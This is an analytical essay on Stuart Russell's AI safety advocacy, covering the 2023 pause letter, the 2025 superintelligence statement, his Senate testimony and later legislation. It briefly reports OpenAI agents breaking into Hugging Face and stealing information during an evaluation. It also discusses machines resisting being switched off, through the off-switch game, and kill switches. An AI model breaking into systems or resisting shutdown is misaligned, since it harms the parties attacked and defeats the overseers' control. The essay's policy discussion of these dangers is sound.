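Some evidence suggests that officials noticed the letter. The Future of Life Institute claimed in its FAQs that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge member states to adopt its ethical principles for AI more quickly. Russell also told the World Economic Forum that European politicians had called for an emergency global summit and that Charles Schumer, the leader of the US Senate, was planning strict regulation. In December 2023, Schumer's office published *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*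 (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk, in which Russell thanked the Senate for its "serious and bipartisan engagement".

But politicians had other reasons to pay attention. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4 the same month as the letter. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop further GPT releases. TIME itself credits recent advances in AI as well as warnings from scientists. When the World Economic Forum asked Russell why the world was paying attention as never before, he credited LLMs, especially ChatGPT, which had given people "a taste of what real AI would be like".

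The arrival of a product that politicians could try for themselves explains governments' reaction more convincingly than the letter does. Russell had been giving the same warning since at least 2014, and governments had not reacted like this. The letter probably helped to a lesser extent by giving them a respectable list of experts to cite and a definite proposal to discuss.

Governments were also more receptive to regulation than to the pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing where Russell testified that July, dismissed the idea of a pause. By September 2026 Russell no longer thought governments were paying attention. "It is like they are not listening," he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV. He said AI companies were in effect warning governments that they might kill everyone and asking someone to stop them, and governments were responding with tax breaks and data centres.

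### Could anyone have enforced it?

Critics argued that a pause was impossible because no company could trust its rivals to keep to it. Suppose two laboratories are deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gets a benefit of 3, because the technology becomes safer and neither falls behind. If both carry on, each gets 2. If only one carries on, it gets 5 by taking the lead and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each laboratory does better by carrying on, even though both would prefer a joint pause to both carrying on.

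The signatories' answer was to make the pause verifiable. If a laboratory knew that its rival would discover any secret training within a month and resume too, it could expect only a short lead from cheating. That might be worth 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from keeping its word. The institute thought the laboratories might privately welcome such an agreement, because it would relieve the pressure to compete.

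The reasoning works only if the laboratories want safety more than they want a short lead. Perilli doubted that they did. He told Struckman and Kupiec that being the first to build AGI was a "once-in-the-lifetime chance", and that nobody who realised this would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. If a month's lead might decide who built AGI first, it would be worth far more than 2.5, and the agreement would collapse. Outsiders also had no established way to check what a laboratory was training.

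When Science Friday asked Russell about researchers who might ignore the rules, he suggested that hardware manufacturers might build chips that run only programs with a safety certificate. He said there were only a handful of these manufacturers and that they had already cooperated worldwide on technology to stop people copying films and music. Such chips could help in the long run, but nobody could have designed them, agreed on the certificates and replaced the hardware in existing data centres within the six-month pause.

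Russell also rejected the claim that technology cannot be regulated, arguing that governments already regulate aircraft, cars and medicines. That is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation, but a weaker argument for the pause, because governments developed those rules over decades and the letter asked laboratories to stop immediately.

Russell's favourite precedent is the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California, which biologists held to agree on limits for genetic engineering after halting some experiments themselves. He likes to quote one of the organisers, Paul Berg, who wrote in 2008 that once commercial interests dominate the discussion, it is too late. By 2023 companies were competing to put LLMs into search engines and office software. If Berg was right, a voluntary pause had little chance, and the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, was more realistic.

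### Was six months enough?

Other critics thought the letter asked for too little. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that carrying out the letter's proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would create the political will to finish the work.

This admission is a problem for Russell's explanation. If the purpose was to let regulation catch up, a pause that ended before the regulations existed would not have achieved it. A longer pause would have weakened another of the institute's arguments. The institute had reassured people worried about China that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but two or three years might have been long enough.

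The signatories could reply that they had asked for *at least* six months. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". That condition has no fixed date and is stricter than the pause, since it might take twenty years to meet. It is also closer to Russell's own position. He told the World Economic Forum that companies should not pursue AGI unless they already knew how to keep control of it, and he compared going ahead without a solution to generating nuclear power from "uncontained explosions".

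### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal. As Asia Times quotes it, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably". Superintelligence means AI vastly more capable than humans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories included Russell, Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By the end of the month the appeal had almost 65,000 signatures.

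The 2025 demand asked less of companies in the short term than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped work on their next models. Under the new demand, they could keep improving their systems as long as they stayed short of superintelligence, though it would be difficult to tell when a model had come too close.

In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

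The word "prohibition" supports the fellow signatory's reading. Russell's description also leaves out one of the statement's two conditions, that the public must agree. A company that proved its product safe would still have to wait for that agreement, and people might reasonably refuse even a safe superintelligence if it took all their jobs. Russell had made a similar change in 2023, when he described a halt to training as a set of precautions before release. Both descriptions sound more like ordinary product regulation, which is easier to defend, but anyone who reads only them will underestimate how restrictive the documents he signed were.

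### From a pause to a barrier

By September 2026 the heads of some leading laboratories were talking about slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Russell told NDTV it was disappointing that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump did not.

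Russell also mentioned a letter in which more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies warned of an enormous risk to humanity. He thought people should take them at their word, although others suspect that such warnings serve the industry's interests. Unlike most of the 2023 signatories, these researchers work for the companies that would have to pause.

Yet Russell rejected merely slowing down. He compared it to a driver who has been heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now proposes to do 40. He told NDTV that people instead needed "a barrier across the track", which a company could pass only after demonstrating that its system had the necessary safety properties. He thought Amodei was really asking for such a barrier. That seems generous, since coordinating the pace of progress is closer to agreeing on a speed limit. But outside evaluators could become part of a barrier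 if they had the power to stop a release.

A barrier would correct the main weakness of the 2023 request, which is that a driver who stops for six months and then sets off again still reaches the cliff. The barrier stays in place until someone has met the conditions. Russell's examples were aircraft and medicines, which must meet safety requirements before companies can sell them. Regulators have long experience of which tests predict failure in those products, but nobody has an agreed test for whether people can keep control of a machine more capable than themselves. Until someone develops one, the barrier would work as a ban on such machines. Russell would probably accept that, given what he has said about uncontained nuclear explosions.

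By then OpenAI had also lost control of its own systems for a while. Russell reminded NDTV that the company's AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and stolen information. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI later scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. These decisions show that a laboratory can stop when it wants to, which some critics in 2023 had doubted. But OpenAI chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, so its actions fell far short of the public, verifiable, industry-wide pause the letter had requested.

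The break-in is also relevant to when the barrier should apply. Russell described it to NDTV as a set of conditions for "allowing an AI system to be released". But according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a check before public release would have come too late. Later in the interview, when the subject turned to China, Russell went further and said he wanted countries to guarantee that an AI system beyond human control "cannot be built, let alone deployed". The barrier would then apply before training, as the signatories had wanted in 2023.

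## What did he tell the Senate, and what did senators take from it?

On 25 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Russell testified under oath to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The official record, the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five of the eleven members as present. Four of them spoke: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn.

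### The purpose of the hearing

Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to specific recommendations, and to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws". Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the week before. He welcomed these as a start but thought they were vague and unenforceable.

Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal announced that he had concluded the United States needed an AI agency, which would write rules and fund research into countermeasures against machines that had escaped control. He was also considering licences for companies doing high-risk work, independent testing, labels on AI-generated material, and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. Russell supported most of this. Blumenthal had already read the witnesses' written testimony, but nothing Russell said at the hearing can have persuaded him.

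Blumenthal said people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that they pictured a machine out of control. One of his own examples was a device "programmed to resist any turning off". Russell's argument is more worrying because nobody has to program the resistance. In the off-switch game, the robot resists because it is certain about its objective.

The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had also consulted on the pause letter, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) describes Anthropic as a company that aims to lead by example on safety. All three witnesses had signed a statement that May calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so the senators heard from nobody who doubted the danger.

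### The opening statement

Russell began by saying that for most of AI's 80 years, engineers had understood the internal workings of their systems. Over the past decade they had turned to training circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, which work very well although their "internal principles of operation remain a mystery". He did not think large language models were AGI. He called them a piece of the puzzle, and said researchers did not yet know the shape of the piece or where it fitted.

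He estimated that the technology would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars if the field succeeded, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He contrasted this with Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control. He compared how the world ignored the warning to the unanswered email from the aliens, and added that humanity was now back in the office.

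Russell listed bias, disinformation, manipulation and effects on jobs, and offered to discuss any of them. But he said most of his work over the past decade had been on the problem of control. He traced it to the King Midas problem and again gave social media algorithms as the example. He said that with LLMs, "we don't even know what their objectives are". They learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

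The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If people have given a machine the wrong objective, they can replace that objective, or build a machine that is unsure what people want and asks them. If an LLM has picked up goals that nobody chose, engineers first have to find out what those goals are. Russell had devoted much of his last Reith Lecture to assistance games, his remedy for the first problem, but did not mention them in his opening statement.

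He then denied that safety and innovation conflict. In the record, he says there is "no real tradeoff", while *AI Regulation*, the text published by his research centre, omits "real". He argued that an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". That is true of the finished product, but making a product safe can still take time and money. He accepts this in his written testimony, where he says that providers must show that their systems meet safety criteria and, if they can't, "so be it". Some products would then never reach the market, and his real claim seems to be that safety justifies this.

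Russell supported the ideas the subcommittee had already discussed: independent testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body to coordinate with other countries. He added four requests of his own:

1. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
2. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill human beings, particularly if it is attached to nuclear weapons.
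3. Every system should have a kill switch, which its operators must use if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
4. Systems that break the rules should be recalled from the market, whether they have defamed a real person or helped terrorists build a biological weapon.

The last request depends on red lines, behaviours that no AI system may show whatever its benefits. A system that crossed one would face what Russell called "involuntary recall", and its maker could sell it again only after showing that it would never repeat the behaviour. He expected developers to argue that they could not prevent such behaviour in models that cannot tell truth from falsehood, which he said was "no excuse".

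Russell's rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market at once, because the chatbot had already invented a sexual harassment finding against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Russell cites both cases in his written testimony. ChatGPT would probably have stayed off the market, since nobody could explain how it worked, let alone show that it would never defame anyone again.

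Russell ended by predicting that developers would eventually build provably safe AI, whose safety is proved mathematically from stated assumptions and not only tested. Governments could then require it. Until then, he wanted "real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety".

### Where the 14 quadrillion dollars comes from

The estimate comes from the 2022 essay *If We Succeed*, in which Russell asked what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. He took "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, which is higher than about seven in eight Americans have. He admitted the choice was somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise by $674 trillion a year, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion.

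Money that arrives in the future is worth less than money now. Russell discounted it at 5 per cent a year, so that $1.05 next year counts as $1 today. At that rate, an income that continues forever is worth the annual amount divided by 0.05:

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

Rounding up gives the 14 quadrillion he mentioned to the Senate.

The words "at least" are harder to justify. The estimate is a minimum in that it leaves out new inventions, longer lives and anything else that would make people better off than a prosperous American, but it also assumes that the whole increase arrives immediately. The essay gives lower figures of $9.4 quadrillion if the technology comes in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. If nothing happened for twenty years and the full increase then came at once, it would be worth only about $5.1 quadrillion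 today. The result also depends on the discount rate. The immediate increase would be worth about $22.5 quadrillion at 3 per cent and about $6.7 quadrillion at 10 per cent.

In the calculation, Russell also assumed success and did not subtract the cost of achieving it. He called the result a "cash value", although it would be income for the whole world rather than profit for the companies, and investors care about the part they can keep.

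Russell used the number to show senators why companies would not stop by themselves, and these objections hardly affect that argument. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, or companies could keep only one per cent of it, the remaining $135 trillion would be nearly 7,000 times the $20 billion that, according to his written testimony, eight organisations had raised to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023.

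*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the same figure, $13,500 trillion, with the same assumptions, but uses it to illustrate the benefits AGI might bring. Russell also sees that value as part of the danger, because the incentive to pursue AGI grows as the field gets closer to it. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he gives a higher figure, with a minimum of around 15 quadrillion.

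### What the written testimony adds

His spoken statement was a short extract from a much longer document, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023). In the full document, he gives evidence for claims he could only assert at the hearing, and he states several of them more cautiously.

Go programs show why it matters that nobody understands how these systems work. Some are rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Russell's research group found that an average player could still beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. A system can therefore look superhuman in every situation its makers try and still fail in one they did not think of.

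He also expanded on his suggestion that LLMs pick up goals from the human writing they imitate. A model trained on several languages learns to keep them apart, and he thought it might likewise learn separate "modes" for different goals, with a conversation activating one of them. These goals need not be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. He saw no obvious fix except to stop treating LLMs in their present form as a route to AGI, which he did not expect companies to do.

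Russell's written testimony was more careful about social media than his spoken statement. Speaking under oath, he said that the algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by "manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In writing, he said that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" they manipulate people, and that "common sense suggests" people with extreme views are more predictable. He added that researchers could not run large experiments to test this because the platforms keep their data secret. However, a later passage of the written testimony also presented the manipulation as fact. Senators who heard only the spoken statement would not have learned that his main example of the King Midas problem was a hypothesis.

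The document also describes dangers that were new in 2023. Researchers had turned an AI system for discovering drugs into one that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. In an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to obtain them, all in an hour. Russell argued that systems that give such guidance "cannot be allowed to remain in the market".

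He was much less sure about when AGI would arrive. He thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to be enough, and that the field still needed several breakthroughs. AI systems would need a consistent model of the world, a way to build up knowledge over time, and the ability to plan far ahead. As an example of what LLMs could not do, he cited physicists building an observatory to detect gravitational waves, which drew on centuries of earlier work. But he said every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year felt AGI was much closer than they had thought. He used the story of Rutherford and Szilard to argue for preparing early, even if there turned out to be time to spare.

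Russell argued that AI providers should have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. He told people who called AI impossible to regulate that there were far more rules about sandwiches. He pointed out that a restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. He wanted the government to license AI providers and to register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs.

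Russell then admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, and that nobody had a design safe enough to make compulsory. He listed assistance games as a research topic but noted in a footnote that the technology was far from ready to serve as that design. He offered his red lines as a substitute. Any system that crossed one was unacceptable, though a system could still be dangerous without crossing any. He hoped the rules would force companies to do the research needed to guarantee safety.

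The kill switch is also more demanding in Russell's written testimony. It has to stop every copy of the system and anything the system has created, and the provider has to demonstrate that it works. Russell took the idea from guidelines the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in 2018.

### What the senators asked

In the Senate Judiciary Committee record, senators asked Russell sixteen questions, addressed to him alone or to him and the other witnesses, counting a question and its follow-ups on the same subject as one.

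| Senator | Subject | Put to | Russell's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Immediate threats to the 2024 election | All three | Disinformation tailored to each voter |
| Klobuchar | Fake videos of candidates | Russell | Large compulsory labels |
| Klobuchar | Researchers' access to social media data | Russell | Essential, because feeds can shift public opinion unnoticed |
| Blackburn | Consumer privacy | Russell | Companies must disclose when they collect conversations |
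| Blackburn | Whether the industry can regulate itself | Russell | No |
| Blackburn | Whether existing law is enough | Russell | No, and enforcement is poor too |
| Blackburn | How musicians and writers will make a living | Russell | The law was not ready, so ask a copyright expert |
| Blumenthal | A right for individuals to sue | All three | Blumenthal noted nods from the witnesses |
| Blumenthal | Countermeasures against superhuman AI | All three | Fund research, recall unsafe systems, change computer hardware |
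| Hawley | The effect on AI of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Amodei, then the others | "A huge amount of trouble" |
| Blumenthal | America's closest rivals in AI | All three | Britain, with the threat from China slightly overstated |
| Blumenthal | Compulsory "safety brakes" | All three | None, since only Amodei replied |
| Blumenthal | A duty to report failures | All three | Yes, because recalls depend on it |
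| Hawley | The one or two things Congress should do now | All three | Create an agency and remove unsafe systems |
| Hawley | Paying people for their data | All three | None, since only Bengio replied |
| Blumenthal | Open-source models | Bengio, then the others | Trace harmful output and make suppliers liable |

Only two questions were directly about control, which Russell had called his main work of the past decade. Blumenthal asked both, one about countermeasures and the other about safety brakes. None of the six questions that senators addressed to Russell alone was about control.

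Blumenthal talked about the danger repeatedly, and the questions on reporting failures and open-source models are relevant to it. But the senators mostly used Russell as a general expert on technology policy. He answered as one, even on copyright, though he told Blackburn he wasn't an expert on it and recommended a colleague.

### From the aliens to the next election

Blumenthal asked the first question and had clearly read Russell's written testimony. He quoted Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine", which Russell had left out of his spoken statement. He also called Russell's imagined email from aliens "a siren blaring for everyone to hear".

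Russell had used the Rutherford story to warn that AGI might arrive soon after experts dismissed it, but Blumenthal used it to encourage Congress. He said people had also thought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing impossible, so "we know how to do big things". He then asked about the threats to the 2024 election, remarking that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better.

Blumenthal repeated the vivid image of an alien civilisation, but within a few sentences he had moved from the problem it stood for to the next election. He had a practical reason to change the subject, because Congress could do something about election adverts within months, and Russell had not given him a date for the loss of control.

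Russell's main worry was foreign disinformation tailored to each voter, a danger he also described to the World Economic Forum. He proposed that companies encrypt and store everything their models produce. A social media platform could then check whether text came from a machine without seeing anyone's private conversations.

He also wanted independent bodies to rate sources of information, much as auditors check company accounts. He seems to have noticed how this might sound to an American politician, because he later added that he was "absolutely not talking about a Ministry of Truth", the propaganda department in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He said that courts have standards for finding out the truth but don't say what the truth is. Blumenthal evidently took in the disclaimer, since he repeated the phrase when summing up the discussion of elections.

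Klobuchar, who was working on a bill to label election material made by AI, doubted that a small mark at the end of a fake video would help. Russell compared the problem with credit cards, saying that companies hid their charges in 14 pages of tiny print until Congress made them show the main terms prominently. Klobuchar replied that he couldn't compare a credit card to someone falsely telling the country that there had been a nuclear explosion.

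Her objection is fair, because a credit card company is a known business that wants to stay within the law, while someone faking a nuclear explosion will leave off the label. Russell answered only the part about size, suggesting a big red frame around any machine-made image. The frame would help with political adverts from identifiable campaigns. The encrypted store he had described earlier would have been a better reply because it works without the forger's cooperation, though it would miss anything made with a model outside the scheme.

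In answer to Klobuchar's other question, Russell explained why evidence about social media is so scarce. He and his colleagues had negotiated with a large platform for three years for access to data, but the company pulled out at the end. An official at the OECD told him that about ten people had reported the same experience. This is a good reason for the law Klobuchar supported, which would make platforms share data with researchers. It also means Russell had not been able to confirm his own claim about manipulation.

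Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and Russell said no. To show that laws also need enforcement, he estimated that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, "or possibly a trillion", by making automated calls to people on the national Do Not Call list. A trillion would be roughly eight calls a day for every person in the country. The estimate must be far too high, but nobody challenged it, and Blackburn agreed with him about the need for new law.

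### Who controls the machines?

Hawley asked early on "who controls this technology", meaning which companies own it. His nightmare was that one, two or three corporations would run AI and become "governments unto themselves". Russell worries that nobody will control it, not even the corporations.

Hawley spent most of his first round questioning Amodei about Google, which had invested $300 million in Anthropic and reportedly owned at least a tenth of it. He then borrowed Russell's point about disinformation tailored to individuals and imagined a language model, built into Google's search engine, that had the voter files of millions of people. Russell had been describing foreign influence campaigns, but Hawley applied the point to an American company that wanted to hold people's attention and sell them things.

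Hawley's version is a reasonable extension, and it resembles Russell's account of social media, where a company's pursuit of clicks harms its users. But it leads to a different policy, because a senator worried about Google's power might want to break up the company or let people sue it. Neither would help if the smaller companies each built a machine they couldn't switch off.

In the second round, Hawley turned to chips from Taiwan, competition with China, and workers in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Russell told him that an immediate Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cause serious trouble, although he understood there were plans to sabotage the chip factories first. Russell was less alarmed when Blumenthal asked about rivals. He had been in China the month before and thought its developers were mostly copying American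 systems. At an event for the country's top 50 AI start-ups, he said, about 40 had state security as their main customer.

### The two questions about control

Midway through the hearing, Blumenthal described a superhuman AI that might decide by itself to create a virus, poison Washington's water or choose the next president. He mistakenly thought the witnesses all agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's estimate of two or three years referred mainly to biological weapons, and Bengio replied that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades. Russell had written that the timing was very hard to predict, but he did not correct the chairman.

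Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures against such a machine were possible, and whether the new agency should develop them. Russell responded with his fullest argument of the afternoon. He preferred mathematical guarantees to best efforts, and used nuclear power as his model. He recalled that regulators had once required designers to show that a reactor would have a major accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard was now once in 10 million years. Engineers could meet it because they understood their materials and designs, while AI researchers were only beginning to understand theirs.

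He then explained how recall would fund the missing research. About $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, he said, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match it. But a company might go bankrupt if it had to withdraw its product until it could prove the fault would never recur. To avoid this, it would spend its own money on understanding or redesigning its systems. His written figure of $20 billion in three months is less than $7 billion a month, but his argument depends only on private funding being much larger than public funding.

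Finally, he proposed changing how computers decide what to run, an idea he had mentioned to Science Friday in April. Computers now run any program not identified as malicious, and Russell wanted them to run only programs they can verify are safe. At first this could mean checking for a signature from an approved developer. Later, each program could include a proof that it is safe, which the hardware would check. In writing he called the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users".

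It was probably the most radical proposal of the day, because it would affect almost every computer in the world. No senator asked about it. Blumenthal said he had more questions but would turn to Hawley, who asked where most chips came from.

Later, in the second question about control, Blumenthal credited Russell with recommending an obligation to be able to terminate an AI system, noted that Microsoft called this "safety brakes", and asked whether the law should require it. Amodei said it made a lot of sense, because some systems would pass tests and later turn out to be dangerous. Blumenthal then asked Amodei about AutoGPT, software that lets a chatbot act on the internet, and Russell never got to discuss his own proposal.

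Blumenthal also liked the idea of a recall, but as a state attorney general he had seen that consumers often ignored recalls of faulty products. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. If a chatbot runs on its maker's computers, the maker can turn it off for everybody at once, so ignored recalls are a much bigger problem for models that people have downloaded. Amodei pointed out that after releasing a model this way, a company can no longer change it or cut off a user.

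Russell thought suppliers should be liable for what people did with such models. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company.

Blumenthal said that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush. Russell didn't object, though he had helped with the letter calling for a pause and signed it. He didn't ask for a pause in his statement or written testimony either. He may have thought it better to ask lawmakers for permanent rules.

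### Russell, Amodei and Bengio

The three witnesses agreed on a lot, but their priorities differed. Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term and focused his opening statement on the medium-term ones. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected it to supply all of them within two or three years. He recommended protecting the supply of chips, testing new models before release, and funding research into how to test them.

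Bengio was closer to Russell, since he named the loss of control over superhuman AI as a future risk. But he assumed that some dangerous machines would appear however good the rules were. He estimated that regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but didn't show how he reached that number. To address the remaining risk, he wanted secure non-profit laboratories to develop defences, including defensive AI. He wanted several of them, in different democratic countries, in case one of the governments stopped being democratic.

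| | Main concern | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biological weapons within two or three years | Tests before release |
| Bengio | Rogue AI that appears in spite of the rules | International research on countermeasures |
| Russell | Machines whose objectives are wrong or unknown | Recall now, provably safe AI later |

Amodei and Russell quietly disagreed about testing. Amodei hoped regulators could use better tests to identify which models were safe. Russell supported testing too, but his Go example shows how much a test can miss. He wanted developers to understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour, as engineers can for an aircraft's autopilot. Amodei's proposal was easier to put into law in 2023, because tests already existed, however poor, and nobody knew how to provide the guarantee Russell wanted for a large language model.

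### How others reported the hearing

Most of the news coverage led with Amodei's warning. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) named all three witnesses but opened with rogue states and terrorists, and the Press Herald in Maine reprinted the story. The Washington Times (2023) and Fox News (2023) also focused on Amodei and biological weapons. Before the hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) had described the witnesses as Anthropic's chief executive and "two professors".

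Amodei had given reporters a familiar kind of weapon, a date, and results from his own company's research. Russell had also mentioned biological weapons, but as an example of something that should trigger a recall. FedScoop (2023), a site about government technology, was an exception and led with Russell's striking remark that no agency could match private spending on AI. He had said this to explain why recalls were necessary, but by itself it sounds like a reason to think that regulation will fail.

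The senators' own accounts of the hearing reflected the questions they had asked. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, had a quotation under its headline from his remarks about the email, on the need to control AI, and its text began with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, said he had asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

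People already worried about extinction were more pleased. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer had expected to collect a handful of quotations and found "a surprising amount" on the subject. Few questions dealt with control, but Blumenthal described runaway machines at length in his own remarks, and the witnesses brought up the danger when answering questions about other things.

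The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) highlighted for clients the "bipartisan unanimity" that Blumenthal had claimed in his closing remarks. He was referring to the need for the federal government to guide AI, and he and Hawley did agree on that, but not on what it should protect people from first. Hawley's priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security.

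## Could the measures he proposed work, and which became law?

Blumenthal and Hawley turned their hearings into a proposal in about six weeks, publishing the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short outline of a law, on 8 September 2023. Much of it followed the list of possible rules that Blumenthal read out in July before any witness spoke, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Companies building models like GPT-4 would have had to register with an independent oversight body and answer in court for the harm they caused.

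The framework included one of Russell's four requests, the right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. It left out the other three: a switch for stopping a machine, recalls, and a ban on algorithms that decide to kill. It did mention "safety brakes", but the term now meant telling people when AI had made a decision about them and letting a human review it.

Congress never passed it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. That has not become law either. The table shows what had happened to Russell's requests by late 2026.

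| Request | European Union | US Congress | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Law since August 2026, with exceptions | No general law | Partial laws, including in California and Utah |
| No algorithm that decides to kill | AI Act leaves out military uses | Policy of human control over nuclear launch | No role in military weapons |
| Kill switch | "Stop" button for high-risk systems, not yet in force | House bill, stalled | California is studying one |
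| Involuntary recall | Regulators may order one | No law | No law |

### The right to know

Russell's request that chatbots identify themselves as machines was the easiest to grant, because it costs companies little and needs no new technology.

Fraudsters will not obey such a rule, and their victims cannot enforce it. Russell told the senators that it will be very difficult to tell that a machine wrote a short piece of text if someone wants to hide it. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) therefore suggested better ways of proving identity online. Bengio went further at the hearing, proposing that only people who had identified themselves, ideally in person, should be able to hold social media accounts. That would put the burden of proof on people instead of machines, and make life harder for forgers but also for dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

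Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that they make clear they are AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots only when they try to sell something or influence a vote. A newer Californian law covers companion chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. None of these laws gives people the "absolute right" Russell asked for, and it is unclear how they would apply to a call-centre worker who reads out answers written by a language model.

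### Algorithms that decide to kill

In his written testimony, Russell extended this ban from armies to civilian life. He imagined a front-door security camera fitted with a weapon to deter intruders. He suggested that the simplest rule would be to bar computers from controlling any device designed to inflict physical harm.

That rule covers far too much, because it includes guided missiles, which computers steer to targets that people have chosen. A rule about who makes the decision would allow those missiles but would be very hard to check. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors have left. This favors the compromise Russell was willing to accept, a ban on small anti-personnel weapons, since inspectors can at least measure a drone's size.

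Russell conceded in a footnote that a general ban "seems politically difficult". He proposed starting with nuclear launch decisions, where the United States and China had already said that AI should not be involved. There has been some progress, though no treaty has come of it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar policy into that year's defence law.

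In December 2024, 166 countries at the UN General Assembly voted for further talks on other autonomous weapons, and three voted against. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none exists yet. A group of government experts in Geneva has until the end of the year to work out what an agreement might contain. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block it.

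### The kill switch

The kill switch Russell proposed has to stop every copy of a system. The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts consider such switches impractical. An AI system runs on thousands of machines in data centres around the world, with backups meant to keep it running through a power failure.

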